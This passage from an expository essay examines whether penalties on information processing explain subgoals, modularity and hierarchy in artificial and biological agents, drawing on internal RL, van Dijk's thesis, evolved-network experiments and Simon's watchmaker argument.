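Kobayashi and colleagues next tested whether these pieces could help a network learn the longer tasks by trial and error, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that uses future information with a policy that uses only the past, and trained only this policy. It picks a code, which remains active until the gate opens. They call this "internal RL" because the policy acts on the network's activations instead of choosing movements directly.

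If every code led reliably to one of the four subgoals, choosing codes at random would complete the six-subgoal grid task about once in 4,096 attempts. Sampling individual actions from the pretrained network succeeds only about once in a million attempts, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning almost no successes to learn from.

Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, based on the median of 30 runs. For the ant, this rate is relative to the 70% achieved by the agent that produced the recordings, so even a full score would mean completing the task only 70% of the time. None of the alternatives learned either task within a million episodes:

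- Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions failed because it saw too few successes.
- Internal RL with a metacontroller trained jointly with the base network stayed close to zero.
- CompILE, an earlier method for learning routines from recordings, also stayed close to zero.
- A version that had to choose a new code at every step started with a fairly high success rate but didn't build on it.

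The final comparison shows what lasting codes add. Both versions could use the frozen network's subgoals to explore, but the version without lasting codes makes many more choices per episode, so it is harder to tell which choices led to the reward. Kobayashi and colleagues support this with a calculation for a simplified case, in which random variation in the learning signal grows with the number of individual actions but not with how long a code lasts.

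The comparison leaves out some of what internal RL requires. In the grid world, training the metacontroller used about 33 million recordings, including repeats, which had to show nearly optimal behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues argue that a hierarchy should be judged partly by whether its later benefits justify the effort of discovering it, and this can't be judged from a single new task. Kobayashi and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its median success on the longer task. Reward therefore helped to select the version of the metacontroller they reported, although it received no reward during its own training. They advise caution because they tested the method only in simple, controlled environments.

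### Replication and language models

There seems to be no published replication yet. The programmer lucidrains (2025) released an open-source version, *metacontroller*, and by February 2026 contributors had it working at a basic level in a different grid world. They were still adding the coloured-squares environment then, so we can't yet use it to judge whether the original results hold up.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest using their method to improve reasoning in language models, but haven't tested this. Other researchers have found signs of hierarchy in these models. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning first improves how accurately a model carries out individual steps, and that further progress then depends on better high-level planning. This order of improvement doesn't show that limited information separates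 the two abilities.

Subgoals have also collapsed into single steps in language-model agents. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, studied HiPER, an existing method in which a model writes down a subgoal and decides at every turn whether to keep or replace it. By the end of training, the model was replacing a subgoal it had kept for only one turn on 55% of all turns in simulated household tasks and 60% in online shopping.

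Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added one penalty for replacing a subgoal too soon and another for keeping it too long, based on limits of two and eight turns. Early replacements fell to 7% and 15% of turns, and subgoals lasted 4.0 and 2.9 turns on average. Success rates also rose, as the table shows for each method's best version during training:

| Model | Task | HiPER | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
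| Qwen3-0.6B | Household | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Shopping | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Household | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Shopping | 1.8% | 17.6% |

Each figure is an average of only three training runs. By the end of one HiPER run, less than 2% of the model's output was still in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from preventing such breakdowns rather than from longer subgoals. The penalties show that an agent may need an incentive to keep its subgoals, but they depend on how long a subgoal has lasted, not on how much information it takes to choose a new one.

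## Is informational pressure enough on its own?

Van Dijk ends his thesis with a proposal for anyone who wants to explain organised behaviour or produce it: imposing limits on an agent's cognition "may suffice". The argument behind this has three premises:

1. Processing information is costly.
2. Evolution or learning shapes agents towards the best trade-off between reward and that cost.
3. In a structured world, the best trade-off has subgoals, regions or levels.

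If all three are true, informational pressure explains why agents have these features. But just before making the proposal, van Dijk writes that an agent's organisation can only come from its goals, its body and "the organisation that is available in the environment". Genewein and colleagues also trace their abstractions to the structure of the utility function. So informational pressure could be necessary for these features but not enough to produce them.

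### Is information costly in the way the models assume?

The idea that brains economise on information is much older than these models. In the 1950s, the psychologist Fred Attneave and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the brain recodes sensory messages to remove redundancy, the part of a channel's capacity that a message wastes. Barlow later concluded, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), that they had put too much weight on economy.

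One of his reasons was anatomical. The two human optic nerves have just over two million fibres, but the first visual area of the cortex probably has about a billion neurons. The cortex can't have more information about a scene than the eyes sent it, so if its capacity is greater, its redundancy must be greater too. Barlow also argued that a compact code makes learning difficult. To learn how often something happens, a brain needs neurons that are active for that thing and for little else. In a simple model, counting R different inputs accurately takes about R neurons, although log₂ R are enough to tell the inputs apart. For 1,000 inputs, that means about 1,000 neurons instead of ten.

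Van Dijk replies that the parsimony hypothesis is about discarding information the agent doesn't need, not about storing the rest compactly. Barlow makes the same distinction. He calls the discarding "selective coding", accepts that it happens in the senses, and complains that people confuse it with redundancy reduction. His change of mind therefore doesn't count against the parsimony hypothesis. Van Dijk adds that with redundant storage, each bit the brain keeps takes more resources, which increases the pressure to keep fewer bits.

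But if that is right, a bit doesn't stand for a fixed amount of work. In Barlow's simple model, doubling the number of inputs adds one bit and doubles the number of neurons, so a penalty on neurons can favour a different arrangement from a penalty on bits. In the office building with four doors and sixteen desks, identifying a desk takes 4 bits whether the person does it in one stage or two. With one neuron for each alternative, choosing among all the desks at once takes sixteen neurons, while choosing a door and then a position in the room takes eight. Splitting the choice saves half the neurons but no bits. (The smaller set has no neuron for any particular desk, so it would be worse at counting how often each desk had been the goal.)

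Van Dijk points out that evolution can weaken or remove senses as well as sharpen them, as in blind cave fish and moths that have lost their hearing. This matters because there would be no trade-off to study if evolution always pushed senses to the limits of physics. Some senses do seem close to those limits. He mentions light-sensing cells in toads that respond to a single photon, pits in vipers that detect temperature differences of 0.003°C, and a fly that notices when a sound reaches one ear 1.5 microseconds before the other. He argues that these examples show only that precision was sometimes worth the resources it required.

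This is plausible, but such examples can't test the hypothesis, because any sense, sharp or dull, fits some value of β. Even the cave fish are ambiguous. Once an eye is no longer useful, mutations that damage it do no harm, so it can degenerate whether or not losing it saves energy.

Van Dijk also asks how an animal under pressure to economise could reach such precision. In his simulation, an agent in a grid world starts out blind. It acquires just enough sensory information to do one task as well as possible, then moves to the new task it can already do best with that sensor, adds what that task requires, and repeats the process. After optimising for seven of the 46 tasks, it performs nearly as well as possible across all of them, and after seven more it can't improve further. This works because even the smallest sufficient sensor carries information about the world that doesn't show in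 the agent's actions. In his examples, the sensor carries two to three times as much information about the world as about the action, and the surplus often helps with other tasks. The penalty on information keeps each addition to the sensor small, but the agent adds anything only because it earns reward for doing more tasks.

### Does the best trade-off settle how an agent behaves?

Even if evolution pushes agents towards the best trade-off, that trade-off is different for each value of β, and several policies may be equally good at the same value. For example, an agent whose possible goals are all both further north and further east can go north whatever its goal is, go east, or toss a coin each time. All three choices keep it on a shortest route, and none uses goal information at that point. So the penalty gives the agent a reason to ignore its goal there, but doesn't determine which route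 becomes its habit.

Splitting a decision across levels never reduces the total information it takes, so a single-level agent is at least tied for best unless some part of the agent has limited capacity or can process information using fewer resources per bit.

Van Dijk designed his scenarios so that keeping to preferred paths, using memory and forming abstractions would not improve the agent's performance. He regards this as a strength, because only the penalty on information could then account for these behaviours. But it also makes it easy for the penalty to have an effect, because it only has to break ties between policies that earn the same reward, and such ties are common in grid worlds. If a goal is ten cells north and ten cells east, walking north and then east takes twenty steps, the same as any other shortest route. On open ground, where a person can walk diagonally, that route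 would be 41% longer than the straight line (20 metres instead of about 14.1, if each cell is a metre wide).

Van Dijk acknowledges this difficulty. In continuous space, the straight line is the only fastest path, so pressure to process less information can't affect the route of an agent that must be as fast as possible. He notes that animals rarely have to be perfect, and that more routes become acceptable if "good enough" will do. That is reasonable, but the animal then travels farther to process less information, and whether it should do so depends on how much extra distance is acceptable for each bit saved.

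### Taking away the structure

We can see how much of the organisation comes from the world by removing the world's structure, keeping the penalty, and working out what the formulas predict. The predictions below are deductions, not experimental results.

In the earlier graph, a bridge joins two clusters of four places. A person who starts away from the bridge needs 1.15 bits of goal information for the first step and, if they cross the bridge, another 1.58 bits on the far side. If a direct path joined every pair of places, the person would need log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits for the first step and none afterwards, so there would be no subgoal. In both graphs, an observer who watches the whole trip, including where it ends, learns the same total of 2.81 bits, because any of seven places could have been the goal. The bridge only lets the person delay using some of that information.

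An empty field made of cells is less extreme, since reaching the goal still takes many steps. Suppose a walker enters at the south-west corner of a field with ten rows, goes north until level with the goal, and then turns east. If the goal is equally likely to be in any row, deciding whether to turn takes 0.47 bits of information in the first row, 0.72 bits when five rows are left and 1 bit when two are left. Weighting these figures by how often the walker gets that far, as van Dijk does in his maps, makes them fall gradually from 0.47 to 0.2 bits. With or without the weighting, no cell in the middle of the field stands out as a doorway would.

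The edges of the field still provide some structure. In open grids, for example, Archer and colleagues found that corners could be useful waypoints. If the field had no edges, so that an agent walking off one side came back on the other, every cell would have the same surroundings. Any solution with a subgoal in one cell would then have an equally good copy with the subgoal in the next cell.

A small goal memory would still divide an open field into regions, because the designer fixes the number of labels. But in a square field, if the best way to split it in two is down the middle, splitting it across the middle is just as good. The field would also have no natural number of regions. A field of 100 cells can be divided into 2, 4, 5 or 10 equal groups, and each division would use the full capacity of a memory with that many labels.

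Suppose the agent moves by pressing one of four buttons, and the designer randomly assigns the buttons to directions in each cell, so the button for north in one cell may be the button for west in the next. The agent knows the assignment in every cell, and the walls and routes stay the same.

Renaming the buttons in a cell does not change the goal information the agent needs. I(G;A|W) compares what the agent does for one goal with its habit in the same cell, and the new names apply to both. Renaming also has no effect on loaded and dropped information or on the labels in a small goal memory. An agent that limits only its use of goal information would therefore still have subgoals at doorways and at the crossings between them, and its regions would still tend to follow the walls.

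State information is different, because I(W;A) measures how much the agent's choice of action in each cell differs from its average across all cells. In a corridor that leads east to the goal, an agent with ordinary buttons always presses the same one and needs no information about its position. If that button is swapped with another in half the cells, the agent needs 1 bit per step to take the same route. Van Dijk's compass-like regions should fade under such swaps, as he expected for actions whose results vary by place. His division of moves into east-west and north-south choices should fade too. The swaps would also break up the Tübingen group's abstractions, which rely on one action working well in several situations.

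One line of research depends on structure in how places connect, and the other on whether the same action is useful in many situations. An agent penalized for using both kinds of information would be harder to predict, because shuffling could also change which route it chose.

**One dominant goal.** In the office building, a person normally needs 2 bits to choose the door and 2 bits to choose the desk. Suppose one desk is now the goal 97% of the time and the other fifteen share the remaining 3% equally. On average, choosing the door then takes only 0.20 bits, and choosing the desk inside takes 0.11 bits. The second choice still takes 2 bits in the three less popular rooms, but the person rarely goes there.

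With a penalty on information, the person may stop using the goal altogether. If finding the right desk is worth 1 util, always going to the favourite desk gives 0.97 utils and uses no information. Finding the right desk every time adds 0.03 utils but takes 0.31 bits, so it is better only if the penalty is less than about 0.1 utils per bit. When all the desks are equally common, this threshold is about 0.23 utils per bit. If the penalty is between the two thresholds, the change in the odds alone could remove the subgoal at the door, although every trip would still pass through a door.

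In all three cases, some or all of the organisation disappears even though the penalty on information remains. Van Dijk's claim that informational pressure "may suffice" is therefore good advice for a designer who already has a structured world and a varied set of goals. But it does not fully explain why agents have subgoals, because it leaves out what he himself concedes.

### What the models start with

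Some of this structure comes from the world and some from the model's designer. The designer chooses the possible goals or situations, their probabilities and the value of each action. The designer also decides what counts as part of the state, where to penalize the use of information and, in several models, how large a component can be.

These choices are not unusual for a model, but they limit what the models can explain. The models derive subgoals from goals, but they don't explain where the goals come from. If every action in every state were worth the same, the best policy would be one that used no information, such as repeating a single action forever, so informational pressure alone can't give an agent a reason to go anywhere in particular.

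Van Dijk's patrolling robot comes closest to being an exception. It keeps obstacles pushed down to make its later decisions easier, although it gets no reward for doing so, and van Dijk describes this as an intrinsic drive to simplify the world. But the robot has something to simplify only because it is rewarded for going round the track. The agent in the simulation of evolving sensors also adds new tasks to its repertoire, but it takes all of them from a list of 46.

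### A pattern in behaviour or a part of the agent?

Even where a model derives a subgoal, the agent may not represent that subgoal internally. The informational measures depend only on which actions the agent takes for each goal in each state. An agent with a huge table listing the right move for every combination of state and goal would have the same goal-information transitions as an agent that first remembers a doorway and then a cell, even though no entry in the table would stand for a doorway.

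Van Dijk accepts this as a feature of his approach, which treats cognition as whatever links sensing to acting. He does argue that any organism able to switch between coherent patterns of behaviour, even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, must have some internal representation related to its goal. But an animal can represent being hungry without representing the doorway it must pass through to reach food.

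Finding out whether an agent represents a subgoal requires looking inside it or interfering with it. Changing the representation should change where the agent goes next, as it did in the networks that formed subgoals from prediction alone. Researchers can also check whether some part of a network computes the answer to part of a problem, as Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) did in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* with networks that evolved in simulation.

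Their networks received eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to return a single answer. One way to find it is to check whether both inputs are 1 in each of four neighbouring pairs, group the four results into two pairs and check whether exactly one result in each pair is true, then check whether this holds for both pairs. A network can also give the right answers without working out any of these intermediate results. Mengistu and colleagues counted an intermediate result as present if a neuron, or a group of neurons in one layer, separated its true cases from its false ones across all possible inputs.

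When evolution selected only for correct answers, the networks tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer. When it also selected for fewer and shorter connections, they solved significantly more of the intermediate problems and combined the results step by step. Both groups performed similarly in the end, so the difference would have been hard to detect from behaviour alone.

### The cost of connections

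In these simulations, the hierarchy comes from a penalty on wiring, not on information. They followed earlier experiments on why biological networks have modules, which are clusters of parts with many connections inside them and few between them. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) evolved networks to decide whether an artificial retina of eight pixels showed an object on both its left and right sides. Some populations were selected for performance alone. In others, selection also penalized the total squared length of the connections a quarter of the time.

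After 25,000 generations Clune and colleagues compared the two groups. They also took networks that had reached perfect performance, changed the task, and counted how many generations the networks needed to adapt:

| Median result, or share of trials | Performance only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Separate modules for left and right | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
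| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections within modules with the number expected by chance. Networks without modules can also perform perfectly, which helps explain why selection for performance alone did not make the networks modular. As in van Dijk's grid worlds, a structured task was not enough, and a penalty was also needed to favor some solutions over others that worked equally well.

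The cost also increased modularity in a task with no separate parts, where the network had to detect whether any four pixels were black. The increase was smaller than in the divided task, but it suggests that economy can produce some structure the task doesn't require. This is a problem for van Dijk's view that organisation can only come from the environment, the goals and the body, unless the arrangement of the inputs and layers counts as part of the body.

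Mengistu and colleagues found something similar for hierarchy. They generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolution or selection for performance. Networks with few connections tended to be hierarchical, by a measure based on how unequally the neurons can influence the rest of the network. So selecting for few connections makes hierarchy likely even without selection for performance on a task. But having few connections doesn't automatically make a network compute useful intermediate results, so the count of intermediate problems is the better evidence that penalizing connections helped networks divide up the task.

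Hierarchy and modularity usually rise together, but hierarchy doesn't depend entirely on modularity. When Mengistu and colleagues selected for low connection cost and against modularity, the networks were no more modular than those evolved without a connection cost, but they were more hierarchical and adapted faster. All the tasks in these experiments were hierarchical. The researchers expect that connection costs are only one of several causes of hierarchy, and they couldn't rule out that having fewer connections to adjust explains some or all of the faster adaptation.

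Connection costs are a form of parsimony, but the information measure I(W;A) would not capture them. In the main task of Mengistu and colleagues, 36 of the 256 possible inputs require the answer "true". If all inputs are equally common, every network that solves the task perfectly transmits 0.59 bits from its inputs to its answer, whether it is tangled or hierarchical, so a penalty on those bits would favour neither. An informational model could favour the hierarchical network only by penalising what happens between the network's parts, as the Tübingen models with several units do. The researcher would then have to specify the parts and the penalty for each.

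These experiments also give a reason not to assume that evolution finds the best trade-off. Mengistu and colleagues had to reward networks for behaving differently from the rest of the population. Without that reward, evolution didn't reliably produce working networks, whether or not there was a connection cost.

### Goals that change

Modules can also evolve without any penalty on connections. According to Clune and colleagues, the leading explanation before theirs came from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon in 2005. Kashtan and Alon evolved networks while repeatedly changing the task, so that each new task combined the same parts differently, as when the retina task switches between "both sides" and "either side". The networks evolved a module for each part, and after a change they only had to rewire the connections between modules. With a fixed task, even a network that starts out modular soon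 loses its modules, because new connections between them improve its performance, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues built a version simple enough to solve mathematically and used it to explain why changing goals can also speed up evolution.

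Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost with a fixed task produced about as much modularity as changing tasks did at their most effective, and significantly more than slowly changing tasks did. Combining a connection cost with changing tasks produced more modularity than either alone.

Changing goals don't always increase modularity. In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target kept alternating, but modularity didn't increase with any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change. Alternating goals aren't necessary for modularity either. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner argue in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) that modules also evolve when a network has to produce a new pattern of gene activity in some conditions and keep its old pattern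 in others. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, adding a second pattern raised an average modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

Evidence from living things is less settled. Researchers reported that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions that finding.

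Kashtan and Alon's explanation competes with parsimony because it needs no penalty on wiring or information. Like van Dijk's model, though, it relies on a set of goals with parts in common. Van Dijk's agent is given its goal on each trip and tries to use as little of that information as possible, whereas Kashtan and Alon's networks receive no input identifying their current task and have to evolve again whenever it changes. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's case is closer to van Dijk's, because one network has to handle both conditions without changing its genes.

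### Faster learning

For an agent that learns during its lifetime, learning new tasks sooner is the equivalent of faster evolution. Van Dijk recognises this as an alternative explanation of subgoals and abstractions, but raises two objections. An agent can't know which structure will help with tasks it hasn't met yet. And a need to learn new tasks can't explain structure that appears in an agent with no new tasks to learn, as in his models.

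Past tasks are often a reasonable guide to future ones, so the first objection is weaker than it sounds. His own agent also relies on the probability that its goals will stay the same. The second objection shows that the patterns he measured can arise without learning, but not that real animals have subgoals for the same reason his agents do.

The two explanations may work in sequence. Van Dijk suggests that informational pressure could produce structure before the agent has any use for it, and that new abilities could then build on that structure. Clune and colleagues similarly argue that selection for adaptability can't begin until there is enough modularity to speed up adaptation, and that penalising connections could produce this initial modularity. The networks they evolved under such a penalty did adapt faster, which supports the second step in the sequence.

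Faster learning can also be a kind of parsimony. In Solway and colleagues' account, a shorter description means a shorter search. But the effort saved there is in finding a good policy, whereas in van Dijk's account it is in carrying one out.

### Parts that hold together

Herbert Simon gave a more general reason for hierarchy in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One adds the parts one by one, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption ruins only the unit he is working on.

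If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, the first watchmaker has to add about 2.3 million parts for every finished watch, and the second about 1,200. The first number is about 2,000 times the second (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). Simon concluded that complex systems will often consist of stable parts within stable parts, because such systems need much less time to form than their rivals.

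Simon also observed that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their components interact strongly within each part and only weakly between parts. A building divided into rooms is similar, with many ways to move within a room and few ways to leave it. Simon's argument could therefore explain why agents so often live in worlds with the structure that van Dijk's model requires, and to that extent it completes the informational account. But the argument also applies to brains. If they too evolved from parts that were already stable, they could have levels for a reason unrelated to limits on information processing.
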